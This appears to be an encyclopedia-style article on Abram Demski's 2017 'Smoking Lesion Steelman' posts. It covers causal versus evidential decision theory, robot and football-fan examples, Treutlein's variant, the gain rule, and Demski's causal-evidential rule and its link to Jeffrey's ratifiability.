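# Demski's "Smoking Lesion Steelman II" and lesion problems for evidential agents that learn

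## The smoking lesion and Demski's robot version of it (2017)

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. Its two best-known theories both recommend the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. They differ over which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) treats the act as an outside intervention, which gives no evidence about the act's own causes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probabilities that hold once the agent learns that it performs the act, so it counts what the act reveals as well as what it causes. This difference doesn't affect most everyday choices, but it matters when a hidden fact influences both what the agent does and how things turn out for it.

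The smoking lesion is the usual example of such a hidden fact, and philosophers have long used it to argue against EDT. In 2017 Abram Demski, a researcher who joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that year, wrote three forum posts on whether the example, or any repair of it, gives a reason to prefer CDT. He called his repair a steelman, meaning the strongest version of an argument. Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) came first, and MIRI's (2017) newsletter of 16 August listed it as new. "Smoking Lesion Steelman II" followed on 2 October. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) cited the first post as an example of the institute's most significant decision-theory results of the year.

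### The classic problem

In the smoking lesion problem, a person believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated, but that smoking does not cause the cancer. A lesion (in some versions a gene) causes each of them separately. She mildly enjoys smoking and badly wants to avoid cancer. Almost everyone says she should smoke, because she either has the lesion or doesn't, and giving up cigarettes would take away the pleasure without changing that.

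Write U(s, a) for the utility of doing a when the world is in state s. The two theories score an act like this, with the sum running over the states:

EDT: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s, a)

CDT: V(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) · U(s, a)

The expression do(a) means that something outside the situation sets the act to a, which cuts the links into the act from its causes. The lesion is a causal parent of the decision, meaning that it directly influences which act the agent chooses. With the link from lesion to smoking cut, the act carries no information about the lesion, so P(lesion | do(smoke)) equals P(lesion).

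Suppose smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100, and everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Half the population has the lesion, with a rate of 80% among smokers and 20% among non-smokers. An EDT agent scores smoking at 1 − 80 = −79 and abstaining at −20, so it abstains. A CDT agent puts the chance of the lesion at one half whichever act it considers, so it scores smoking at 1 − 50 = −49 and abstaining at −50, and it smokes.

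If the agent could observe whether it had the lesion, its act would give it no further evidence about the lesion, and the CDT and EDT formulas would give the same answer. They can differ only when the agent does not observe some causal parent of its decision. Most of what follows is about whether an agent has to be in that position, and what it should do if it is.

The philosopher David Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT endorses an irrational policy of "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but deny that Lewis's own case, Newcomb's problem, supports it. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a small visible sum alone. EDT agents leave the small sum and end up rich. Demski was also uneasy about Newcomb's problem. It had been the original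 motivation for CDT, but his circle now counted it against CDT because of the retort "Why ain'cha rich?" The smoking lesion had become the more popular argument for CDT in his circle because that retort doesn't apply to it.

### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT reply that the agent in the story does observe enough. A lesion would presumably make someone smoke by giving her a craving, or "tickle", which she can feel before she decides. Once she has taken the craving into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so P(lesion | craving, smoke) = P(lesion | craving). An EDT agent then smokes, just as a CDT agent does. Arif Ahmed endorses this reply, the tickle defence, in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

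Wolfgang Schwarz (2021) points out in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that the defence assumes the lesion works through desire and that the agent knows her desires by introspection. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which the gene also affects whether an agent who intends to smoke actually does. Ahmed replies, and Schwarz agrees, that the agent's real options are then trying to smoke and not trying, and that trying is no evidence of the gene.

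Schwarz is less happy about introspection. Decision theory asks an agent to maximise expected utility relative to its beliefs and desires, and an agent could always do this without any knowledge of them. Ahmed suggests that deliberation would supply this knowledge, because someone who becomes sure that she will smoke learns of her desire. Schwarz objects that she has already made up her mind by then, and that while she is still undecided, the hypothesis that she smokes is still bad news.

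### Where does the correlation come from?

Demski objected instead that the classic problem is ill-posed. It stipulates that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, and an EDT agent is expected to abstain. But if EDT agents abstain, they do so with or without the lesion, so smoking and the lesion are not correlated among them. The statistics could come from other people, who choose in some other way, but then it is unclear why an EDT agent should treat them as evidence about itself. In Demski's later vocabulary, the problem is not calibrated. He noted that *Cheating Death in Damascus* finds a similar fault in a related problem, the murder lesion.

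A comment on a later forum post, *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT*, distinguishes two cases by whether the lesion affects a person's reasoning. If it doesn't, her reasoned decision to smoke isn't correlated with cancer, even if smoking in general is. If it does, she may be unable to follow some strategies, and then it is unclear what it means to ask which one she should follow.

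Ahmed's book contains an argument close to Demski's. Suppose the agent knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and knows that if she abstains, she will do so for that reason. Then abstaining shows at most that she follows EDT, which has no bearing on whether she has the gene, so smoking is not worse news, contrary to the supposition.

Schwarz responds with a version of the story in which EDT agents generate the correlation themselves. The gene produces a desire so strong that carriers prefer smoking with cancer to having neither, so they smoke whatever smoking may reveal. Everyone else has at most a weak liking for smoking. Consider a non-carrier who has this weak liking but does not know her own desires. Abstaining is excellent news for her, so as an EDT agent she abstains and gives up a small pleasure for nothing. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent, but it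 seems to meet Demski's objection. Demski had found his own way around that objection four years earlier.

### The robots

Demski's repair started from an idea he partly remembered from an academic paper. CDT and EDT would coincide for an ideal agent that could condition on every input to its own decision. Imperfect agents often can't do this, and EDT then goes wrong. CDT corrects the error by cutting the connections that would have become uninformative if the agent had seen the missing inputs. To test this idea, Demski needed an agent that lacked some specific self-knowledge, and he chose knowledge of its utility function.

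Each robot has a belief module (Demski's "epistemic module") and a decision module. The belief module holds the probabilities, plus causal beliefs if the robot runs CDT, but has no record of the utility function. The decision module combines those beliefs with the utility function to compute the value of each act. The robot cannot read its own source code, and the belief module cannot observe the decision module. The robot therefore always acts on its real preferences but can learn what they are only by observing its own actions.

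The ban on introspection rules out the tickle defence because the part of the robot that weighs evidence cannot detect the craving. The ban has to be strict. Demski argued in his third post, *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* (2017), that enough self-knowledge makes CDT and EDT agree again, even when an agent lacks direct access to all its causal parents. He distinguished the robots as agents that lack this self-knowledge.

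Half the robots are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at +10, and half are non-smoke-lovers, which value it at −1 because of the expense. Both kinds value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and spares the rest. The robots know everything about the situation except what is on the list, so they can't infer anything from their own serial numbers.

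| | Smokes, destroyed | Smokes, spared | Abstains, destroyed | Abstains, spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −90 | +10 | −100 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

The utility function serves as the lesion because it influences the act and determines whether the hunter comes, but the belief module does not observe it. A CDT smoke-lover assigns probability one half to being on the list whatever it does. Its expected utility is therefore 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so it smokes. Oddly, the robot applies a smoke-lover's +10 even to the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover. Johannes Treutlein soon used this feature to build a variant that counts against CDT.

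### What the EDT robots do

For EDT robots, the answer depends on how often each kind smokes, which depends on what the robots decide. Demski has every robot take each act at random with a small probability ε. This epsilon-exploration guarantees that some robot smokes, so the probability of destruction given smoking is defined. Non-smoke-lovers have no reason to smoke, so they do it only when exploring, at the rate ε.

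Smoke-lovers cannot settle at that same rate. Smoking would then provide no information, so a smoke-lover would score smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, and would smoke. They cannot all smoke either. Nearly every smoker would then be a smoke-lover and nearly every abstainer safe, so smoking would score about −90 and abstaining about 0. Demski described in words the equilibrium between these extremes, in which smoke-lovers smoke slightly more often than ε, just often enough that they score the two acts equally. Very slight noise in the utility calculations would account for the mixture.

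A commenter who had not found this obvious worked through the numbers. Let n be the share of smoke-lovers, p the rate at which they smoke, and q the rate for the others. By Bayes' theorem,

P(destroyed | smokes) = pn / (pn + q(1 − n))

P(destroyed | abstains) = (1 − p)n / (1 − pn − q(1 − n))

With n = 0.5 and q = ε, a smoke-lover scores smoking and abstaining equally when p = 1.5ε. Suppose ε = 0.01 and there are a thousand robots of each kind. Fifteen smoke-lovers and ten non-smoke-lovers smoke, so the hunter destroys 15 of the 25 smokers, a probability of 0.6. It also destroys 985 of the 1,975 abstainers, almost half. A smoke-lover therefore scores smoking at 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50 and abstaining at 0.5 × (−100) = −50. A non-smoke-lover scores them at −61 and −50, so it goes on abstaining.

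In the commenter's solution, smoke-lovers smoke at a rate of ε times 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²) when their share of the population, n, is below 90%. This gives the factor of 1.5 when n is one half. Above 90%, they smoke at a rate of 10 − 9/n, which is about 53% when n is 95%. A short simulation matched both formulas.

In the evenly split population, 985 of the thousand smoke-lovers abstain and end with −100. The hunter would have destroyed them either way, so they would have ended with −90 had they smoked. Their statistics are accurate, since the hunter destroys a smaller share of abstainers than of smokers. The EDT robots also produce this correlation by their own choices, so the complaint against the classic problem does not apply. But the correlation is thin, because it rests on 25 smokers in a population of two thousand, and most of those 25 smoke because of random exploration or something close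 to it.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Demski had come to the problem suspecting that updateless reasoning would remove every apparent need for causal reasoning. In his usage, an updateless agent chooses a policy as soon as it comes into existence and then follows it, instead of deciding again at each point. In updateless EDT, the agent uses EDT to choose that policy.

This move had already answered what he considered the main effective argument against EDT, a problem called XOR blackmail. An honest and accurate predictor sends a letter demanding money only if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster has struck the recipient, or the recipient will pay. An EDT agent that has received the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the disaster hasn't happened. An agent that chooses its policy beforehand refuses, because a policy of paying has no effect on disasters and only attracts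 letters.

Demski saw no such solution for the robots. Updateless agents reason as if they knew less than they do, but that doesn't help here. The decision module has the utility function from the start, and the belief module already lacks it. A smoke-lover that adopts a policy of smoking on its first day gets the same bad news as one that smokes later. Demski concluded that this problem seems to require CDT.

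One commenter thought Demski was right if the policy must be a self-sufficient program. But if the program may consult an oracle that reports the robot's utilities, the commenter argued, there is an equilibrium in which both kinds of robot rewrite themselves as CDT agents, though there are also worse equilibria.

Demski replied that the non-smoke-lovers would prevent this from working. A non-smoke-lover does not know that it is one, so according to its belief module, a CDT successor with access to the oracle may well smoke, which the robot values at −1. At even odds, the expected loss is half a unit. The robot would rather write a distaste for smoking into the successor, but that choice is evidence about which kind of robot made it, and Demski expected this to cancel any reason for switching. He had also considered policies that alternate between the oracle and a hand-written utility function,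 but thought that any useful one would reveal too much about the robot's motives. The commenter conceded the point.

### A bad agent design

Demski admitted that the robots are "simply a bad agent design", but he did not think them unrealistic as an extrapolation of the AI systems of 2017, or especially bad as a model of one way people are ignorant of their own values. The obvious fix is to give the belief module access to the utility function, but this removes the robots' ignorance and therefore the argument for CDT. Demski raised this possibility himself. He would have liked an example that did not start from an obviously bad design, but said he had none.

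In a commenter's example, an agent is considering a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, with even chances. The agent can first give up 10 to run a computation that will move the chance of success to either 1% or 99%. Computing first is worth 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5, and attempting the mission without computing is worth −450, so a CDT agent computes. The commenter claimed that an EDT agent would not always do so. If it always computed, it would attempt the mission only after a favourable result. Making the attempt would then be evidence of a 99% chance of success, so attempting the mission without computing would look to be worth 89.

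The answer in the thread was that an EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, including the fact that it has not yet run the computation. On the rare rounds when exploration makes it act without running the computation, it does very badly, so it never chooses to act that way. The commenter came to agree that the example had conflated two ways of dividing the process into computation and action, and kept it only as an indication of how badly designed an agent needs to be before CDT and EDT differ.

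## Two cases in which causal decision theory discards evidence

Demski's robots act on their real preferences but cannot inspect them. In a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Johannes Treutlein kept this design but changed the payoffs, producing a problem in which CDT robots do worse than EDT robots. Demski wrote in his second post that, after this comment and some other considerations, he had almost entirely given up on CDT.

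### Treutlein's variant

The robots in this version do not care whether they live or die. A smoke-lover gains 10 from the pleasure of smoking but later gets sick and loses 100, unless the hunter destroys it first. A smoke-lover therefore wants to smoke only if the hunter is coming, and a non-smoke-lover never wants to. As before, half the robots are smoke-lovers, and the hunter destroys all of them and no other robots.

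| | Smokes, destroyed | Smokes, spared | Abstains, destroyed | Abstains, spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | +10 | −90 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |

A CDT smoke-lover assigns a 50% chance to being on the hunter's list. It scores smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstaining at 0, so it abstains. But the hunter comes for every smoke-lover, so the agent would have gained 10 by smoking.

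An EDT smoke-lover notices that a non-smoke-lover would lose 100 by smoking, whatever it believed about the hunter. Only a smoke-lover would therefore choose to smoke, so the probability of being a smoke-lover, given smoking, is close to one. The EDT robot scores smoking at about +10 and smokes. A CDT robot can work out just as well who would choose to smoke, but its formula leaves out the link between preferences and act, so it doesn't use this knowledge to score smoking.

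The EDT robots' success depends on how much random smoking there is. Suppose both kinds of robot smoke only when exploring, at the rate ε. Half the smokers are then smoke-lovers, and an EDT smoke-lover that relies on these statistics calculates the same −40 for smoking as a CDT robot does. Smoking breaks even for it only when 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers, so smoke-lovers must smoke nine times as often as the others. A population of EDT robots that starts below this level would go on abstaining. Treutlein's robots avoid this because they infer from the payoffs who would smoke on purpose, and he assumes that hardly anyone smokes by accident.

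Treutlein thought the fault lay in the robots' expected-utility formula. A smoke-lover assigns a probability to being a non-smoke-lover, but then calculates the payoff for that case with its actual, smoke-loving utility function. It therefore treats its own type as unknown in one factor of the product and as known in the other. Treutlein did not think a mistaken causal structure was to blame. He also doubted Demski's explanation of the original problem, that EDT goes wrong when an agent cannot condition on all the inputs to its decision, because he saw nothing wrong in itself with an agent leaving out information it lacks.

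An agent that is really unsure of its utility function would ordinarily use each type's own utilities. Write S₁ and U₁ for being a smoke-lover and the smoke-lover's utility function, and S₂ and U₂ for the other type:

E[U | a] = P(S₁ | a) · E[U₁ | S₁, a] + P(S₂ | a) · E[U₂ | S₂, a]

Robots of both types then get the same scores and act the same way, so their acts are no evidence of their type, and CDT and EDT agree. In Treutlein's variant, smoking scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, and every robot abstains. In Demski's original problem, smoking scores 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining scores −50, so every robot smokes, including those that dislike it. The drawback of this consistency is that the robots no longer act on their real preferences.

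Treutlein was not sure that any CDT-like theory could get his case right. He thought that unless the robot is certain from the start that it is a smoke-lover, some set of payoffs will make CDT abstain when it should smoke.

### The magic sword

A later commenter defended CDT by retelling the variant as a story. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, who do not necessarily know which they are. A magic sword guides a good person to heroic deeds, which good people value at 10 and evil people at nothing. If an evil person takes it, it afflicts them with extreme itching for the rest of their life, which everyone counts as a loss of 100. A good person therefore scores taking the sword at +10 if she is good and −90 if she is evil. These are the smoke-lover's payoffs. (The commenter thought that Treutlein should have put 0 instead of −100 where a non-smoke-lover imagines smoking and being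 destroyed.)

If most people in the kingdom are evil, a good person who doesn't know that she is good seems right to leave the sword alone. CDT also recommends this, unless she is more than 90% sure of being good at these payoffs. The commenter admitted that a real person might feel a warm glow when she imagines wielding the sword, and could infer from this that she is good. But this inference uses information from outside the problem, much as the tickle defence uses the craving. The commenter's verdict was about people who introspect so poorly that they can observe only their actual decisions, and who have never faced a choice that good and evil people make differently.

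The story makes abstaining look sensible, but it doesn't remove the evidence that Treutlein's EDT robots use. An evil person gets 0 from the sword if she turns out to be good and −100 if she doesn't, so she has no reason to take it. Anyone who deliberately takes it is therefore good, and a person can work this out from the payoffs without any warm glow. CDT and EDT disagree about whether she may rely on this evidence while she is still deciding.

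### The gain rule

Demski called Treutlein's case an excellent example and replied with a rule meant to handle both problems. He wanted the robot to learn about its utility function from its act without supposing that the act could change that function. His rule works only for choices between two acts. For each act a, with ā as the alternative, the agent computes

Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(ā))

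The agent updates its beliefs as if it had learned that it does a. Holding those beliefs fixed, it calculates how much better a is than switching to ā by an outside intervention. It then chooses the act with the larger gain.

In the original robot problem, a smoke-lover that smokes concludes that the hunter is probably coming. It compares −90 with the −100 it would get by abstaining, a gain of 10. If it abstains, it concludes that it is probably safe and compares 0 with the +10 it would get by smoking, a gain of −10. So it smokes. These gains are the same under any beliefs, because smoking is better for a smoke-lover by exactly 10 whether or not the hunter comes. Demski worried that the reasoning was circular, since smoking is evidence of being a smoke-lover only if smoke-lovers do smoke, but the circularity is harmless here because the gains don't depend on that evidence.

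Treutlein's variant has no such safeguard. Demski put the gain from smoking at 10 and the gain from abstaining at 0, but Treutlein showed that the second figure was wrong. Let P be the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given that it abstains. Then

Gain(abstain) = P × (0 − 10) + (1 − P) × (0 + 90) = 90 − 100P

This is more than 10 whenever P is below 0.8. With equal numbers of each type, P is highest when no smoke-lover smokes, and even then it is only 0.5. The gain from abstaining is therefore at least 40, so the smoke-lover abstains, just as under CDT. Adding more smoke-lovers to the population doesn't fix this. If all smoke-lovers smoked, only non-smoke-lovers would abstain, so P would fall to zero and the gain from abstaining would rise to 90. Demski conceded that the rule achieved less than he had thought.

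The philosopher Wedgwood had already proposed a similar rule in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*. He argues that an agent should compare its options only within each state of the world, because it cannot affect which state it is in. For a choice between two acts, he takes the midpoint of their values in each state, scores each act by how far its value is above or below that midpoint, and weights the scores by the probability of each state given the act. The result is always half of Demski's gain, so the two rules choose the same act.

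Wedgwood designed his rule for Andy Egan's Psychopath Button case, in which an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to her if she isn't a psychopath and −90 if she is, and not pressing is worth 0. She is virtually certain that only a psychopath would press. If she initially thinks it less than 10% likely that she is a psychopath, then under CDT she should press. Under Demski's rule, pressing has a gain of −90 and not pressing a gain of −10, so she doesn't press, which Egan and Wedgwood think is right.

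Egan's case has the same payoffs as the smoke-lover's, but the act is evidence for the bad state, while in Treutlein's variant it is evidence for the good one. CDT ignores this evidence in both cases. The gain rule gets Egan's case right and Treutlein's wrong because it measures how far an act beats its alternative and ignores how good the outcome is. A smoke-lover that abstains believes it has probably avoided a loss of 90, and under the gain rule this margin outweighs the fact that smoking would leave it better off.

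Wedgwood describes a case of his own with the same feature. A predictor fills two boxes, and the player may take one. If the predictor expected Left, the left box holds $100 and the right one $120. If it expected Right, the right box holds $500 and the left one $1,000. Under Wedgwood's rule, the player should take Left, because a player who takes Left probably gives up only $20, while one who takes Right probably gives up $500. But a player who takes Left can expect $100, and one who takes Right can expect $500. Wedgwood accepts this result but reports that many philosophers he asked disagreed.

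The rule is also hard to extend to more than two options. The natural method replaces the midpoint with the average value of all available acts. Wedgwood found that adding terrible acts that nobody would consider can then reverse the choice between two sensible ones.

Treutlein also suspected that rules of this kind would violate transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. He cited Ahmed's *Push the Button* (2012), which argues that anyone who sides with intuition against CDT in cases like Egan's must violate transitivity in some other case. Ahmed considers violating transitivity untenable and concludes that cases like Egan's do not refute CDT, although he defends EDT elsewhere.

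### Must some causes of a decision be unobservable?

In his second post, "Smoking Lesion Steelman II", Demski returned to unobserved causal parents, without which CDT and EDT would always agree. He split the case for CDT into two questions: whether an agent must have such parents, and whether CDT is the right way to deal with them if it does. The robot example only weakly supported answering yes to the first question, because he had deliberately removed the robots' ability to introspect.

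*Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) argues that the two theories differ even when an EDT agent can observe the common cause or a craving that reveals it. Suppose someone's computer sometimes freezes and she knows nothing about repairing computers. Leaving it alone won't change the chance that it works well, and tinkering will lower that chance, so she should leave it alone. If both claims are about conditional probabilities, they contradict each other. The overall probability that the computer works is an average of its probability if she leaves it alone and its probability if she tinkers, so it can't equal the first and exceed the second. But this argument concerns how an agent may reason, and an EDT agent can still conclude that she should leave the computer alone, whereas Demski was looking for cases in which the two theories recommend different acts.

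No agent can rule out a cosmic ray striking its computer and changing the output of its decision calculation. Demski did not think this supported CDT. The proper protection is fault-tolerant hardware that repeats calculations and keeps spare copies of its memory. An agent might also protect itself by treating bizarre behaviour as a sign that something has gone wrong, but CDT could interfere with this.

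Suppose, with invented numbers, that a computer is damaged in one run in a million. A damaged computer chooses some strange act 1% of the time, and a working one chooses it once in a billion runs. An agent that learns it is about to perform the act should put the chance of damage at about 91%. Under CDT, the agent treats the act as an outside intervention, which is no evidence of damage, so it leaves the chance at one in a million. Damage is a real unobserved cause of the act in this example, but CDT cuts the link between them, which the agent needs to infer that it is probably damaged.

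A better candidate came from Sam Eisenstat, a colleague of Demski's, who suggested that the consistency of an agent's logic might be an unobserved parent of its decision. In his counterexample to an earlier conjecture, an agent reasons as if its choice controlled whether its logic is consistent, and so makes an intuitively wrong decision. Causal reasoning seems to help here, because an act may be evidence that the agent's logic is inconsistent but can't make it inconsistent. An agent that treats consistency as a fixed cause of its act would avoid the mistake.

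Demski was unsure whether consistency should count as a causal parent of a decision in general. Eisenstat's probabilistic version showed that the problem was not limited to agents that rely on proofs, but it was incompatible with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them over time. Demski therefore could neither dismiss the problem nor say whether a well-designed agent would ever face it. Neither candidate settles whether such ignorance is unavoidable. In *coherent care*, a 2026 essay, he put more weight on what agents without introspection can learn from their own behaviour.

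### The absent-minded football fan

Demski was more definite that CDT handles unobserved parents incorrectly. Treutlein's variant had helped convince him of this, and Tom Everitt, an AI safety researcher, had also pointed out to him that CDT fails to use all the available information when planning. Demski's own example is a football fan who always forgets which team is her favourite. She knows that when she buys team merchandise, she almost always buys her favourite team's on impulse. She would love to own that team's mug and would hate to own any other. She is looking at mugs for several teams and wondering whether to buy one.

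Demski gave no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. There are four mugs, and as far as she knows, each is equally likely to be the right one. The right mug is worth +10, a wrong one is worth −10, and buying nothing is worth 0. When she buys a mug, it is the right one 95% of the time.

EDT: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = +9 for buying a mug

CDT: 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−10) = −5 for buying any particular mug

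A fan who follows EDT buys a mug, and one who follows CDT does not. The fan's favourite team is a causal parent of her choice that she does not observe, so CDT cuts the link between them. The value of −5 would be correct if a stranger picked the mug for her at random, but she will pick it herself and is good at picking.

Treutlein's complaint about the robots' formula does not apply to the fan, because she never has to judge one type's situation by another type's preferences. Her utility function is the same whichever team is her favourite, since she likes a mug that matches and dislikes one that doesn't, but CDT still leaves her worse off.

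If the fan simply follows CDT or EDT, it is unclear why she would tend to choose the right team. The classic smoking lesion has the same flaw. Demski avoids it by having the fan compute expected utilities in the usual way and then adding a tiny bonus, which she doesn't notice, to any purchase involving her favourite team. This makes her purchases reliable. For an EDT fan, all four mugs score +9, and the bonus breaks the tie in favour of the right one.

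The bonus helps a CDT fan less. She scores every mug at −5 and going without at 0, so a tiny bonus is never enough to make her buy one, and she builds up no record of good purchases. If she bought mugs only by random exploration, a quarter of them would be right, and −5 would be an accurate estimate. We can make the example fair to her by supposing that she has sometimes had to take a mug. All four tied on those occasions, and the bonus led her to the right one. Her record is then excellent, yet she still refuses to buy whenever she has the choice.

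Demski concluded that EDT and CDT make different mistakes about an unobserved cause. An EDT agent treats evidence about the cause as if it were influence over it, which is why most of the smoke-lovers in his first problem give up smoking without any benefit. A CDT agent correctly denies that it has any influence, but also discards the evidence. The fan should be able to infer that the mug she chooses is probably the right one, without believing that her choice affects which team she supports. She would then have to revise the probability that she supports each team in light of her choice, but also hold those probabilities fixed while she compares the mugs. These requirements seem to conflict, and Demski proposed his combined rule, CEDT, to meet both.

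## The combined rule and its identification with ratifiability

An agent that follows Demski's combined rule uses its choice as evidence once, then holds its beliefs fixed while it compares its options. Suppose it is considering an act c. It first updates on the fact that it chooses c, which may change what it believes about its own preferences or any other hidden cause of the choice. With these new beliefs, it scores every available act as CDT would. It may choose c only if c does at least as well as every alternative:

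E(U | c, do(c)) ≥ E(U | c, do(a)) for every available act a

An act that meets this condition is a fixed point, meaning it still looks best once the agent knows it will take that act. The gain rule used the same quantities, and with two acts, an act is a fixed point exactly when its gain is zero or more. But the gain rule always picked the act with the larger gain, whereas the new rule can accept both acts or neither.

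Demski took the idea from correlated equilibrium in game theory. In one version, an outside source tells each player what to do, and all the players know how likely each combination of instructions is. They are in equilibrium if no player who has heard her own instruction would rather do something else. For example, a driver who sees a green light infers that the cross traffic has red, so she is happy to go. In Demski's rule, the agent's own choice takes the place of the light, and the agent treats it as evidence about the choice's hidden causes.

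Demski first called the rule correlated equilibrium decision theory, or CEDT. A colleague objected that many standards of rationality, including Nash equilibrium and logical induction, also require an output that still looks right once the agent knows it. He kept the initials and renamed the rule causal-evidential decision theory.

### What the rule permits in each case

In the table below, the robots expect almost all smokers to be smoke-lovers. The football fan again has four mugs to choose from and picks the right one 95% of the time.

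| Agent | Act it expects to choose | Belief after updating | Value of that act | Value of the best alternative | Fixed point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover, Demski's problem | Smoke | The hunter is almost certainly coming | −90 | −100 | Yes |
| Smoke-lover, Demski's problem | Abstain | The hunter is almost certainly not coming | 0 | +10 | No |
| Smoke-lover, Treutlein's variant | Smoke | The hunter is almost certainly coming | +10 | 0 | Yes |
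| Smoke-lover, Treutlein's variant | Abstain | The hunter has at most a 50% chance of coming | 0 | −40 or less | Yes |
| Football fan | Buy a particular mug | That mug is 95% likely to be right | +9 | 0 | Yes |
| Football fan | Buy nothing | Each mug is 25% likely to be right | 0 | −5 | Yes |

In Demski's own problem, smoking is worth 10 more than abstaining to a smoke-lover, whatever it believes about the hunter. EDT goes wrong because it compares smoking under the bad news with abstaining under the good news. CEDT applies the same news to both acts, so the news doesn't affect the comparison. Smoke-lovers therefore smoke and non-smoke-lovers abstain, and each kind has only one fixed point.

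In Treutlein's variant, smoking is worthwhile only if the hunter is more than 90% likely to come. A robot that expects to smoke infers that it is a smoke-lover and that the hunter is coming, so it prefers to smoke. A robot that expects to abstain can't tell whether the hunter is coming, so it considers smoking too dangerous. The good fixed point, smoking, also depends on what the robot believes about other smokers. If it had only seen robots smoke at random, abstaining would be the only fixed point.

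The fan has five fixed points. If she expects to buy a particular mug, any other mug has less than a 2% chance of being right and is worth about −9.7 to her. This holds even if she expects to buy a rival team's mug, since that expectation would make her 95% sure that she supports the rival. The rule therefore doesn't explain why her purchases are nearly always right, and Demski had to suppose that whatever process selects among the fixed points selects the right mug.

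The combined rule excludes some acts that CDT would allow. If a strange act is strong evidence that a cosmic ray has damaged the computer, an agent that expects to perform the act will conclude that it should shut down safely instead, so the act is not a fixed point. Demski doubted that this would make a damaged computer any less likely to perform the act.

### Choosing among fixed points

In every example Demski had checked, the act he wanted was among the fixed points. By the end of the second post, he was willing to say that CDT "isn't so far off the mark", provided that the agent knows its act before deciding, has the right causal model and happens to be at the right fixed point. The last condition is a strong one. In Treutlein's variant, a smoke-lover that expects to abstain will find that abstaining is best and so abstain. The rule gives it no way to tell that it would have been better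 off expecting to smoke.

An obvious remedy is to choose the fixed point with the highest expected value. This works in the cases above. The smoke-lover in Treutlein's variant prefers +10 to 0, and the fan prefers any mug at +9 to nothing. All four mugs tie, so her small unnoticed bonus could settle the choice. Choosing the fixed point by gain would be worse, because the smoke-lover would abstain, as it did under the gain rule.

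In "Smoking Lesion Steelman III: Revenge of the Tickle Defense", the last of the three steelman posts, Demski worried that selection by expected value would bring back EDT's mistake by favouring acts that keep bad news from the agent. The worry doesn't apply to his original robot problem, because abstaining, the act that would hide the bad news, is not a fixed point there. But it does apply if smoke-lovers in Treutlein's variant also hate being smoke-lovers and value it at −1000. Both fixed points survive, since this loss is the same whichever act the robot takes. A robot that expects to smoke knows it is a smoke-lover and scores smoking at 10 − 1000 = −990. If it expects to abstain and thinks it has an even chance of being a smoke-lover, it scores abstaining at −500. Selection by expected value therefore favours abstaining. But the robot is a smoke-lover either way, so it gets −1000 if it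 abstains and −990 if it smokes.

Demski thought the robot chooses between fixed points as if a change in its information could change what it is. He proposed applying CDT again at this higher level, to choose among the acts that could be fixed points. But it is unclear which beliefs the robot should use. With the beliefs it held before choosing, it puts the hunter's chances at one half and abstains. If it first updates on which fixed point it will choose, it approves of whichever one that is, and the original question returns. Demski concluded that there was apparently no good answer, except that choosing a fixed point is the same problem as choosing an act.

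### Ratifiability

While working on his rule, Demski realised that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already proposed it in *The Logic of Decision*, under the name ratifiability. Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) sets out Jeffrey's definition, on which an option is ratifiable if, on the hypothesis that the agent finally chooses it, it is at least as desirable as every other option. Jeffrey's slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

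Jeffrey wanted to repair EDT without adding causal notions, so his definition has no do(a). It separates the final decision from the act that normally follows. His example was a prisoner's dilemma. If both prisoners confess, each serves four years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten. Each expects the other to do as she does, so under EDT she compares −1 for silence with −4 for confessing and stays silent. Now suppose that she has settled on confessing. Only some accident could stop her, and an accident would be no evidence about the other prisoner, who has probably confessed too. She therefore compares −4 for confessing with −10 for silence. If she has settled on silence instead, confessing is still better, because she compares 0 for confessing with −1 for silence. Confessing is the only ratifiable option, and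 CDT recommends it too.

This works only if slips between decision and act are uninformative. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which whatever stops one prisoner from confessing is likely to stop the other. Once a prisoner has decided to confess, her staying silent would be good evidence that the other is silent too, so silence scores −1 and confessing −4. Silence becomes the only ratifiable option, but Jeffrey still thought she should confess. Sobel recounts that Jeffrey had defended ratifiability in 1981 but had turned against it by 1983, while finishing the second edition of his book.

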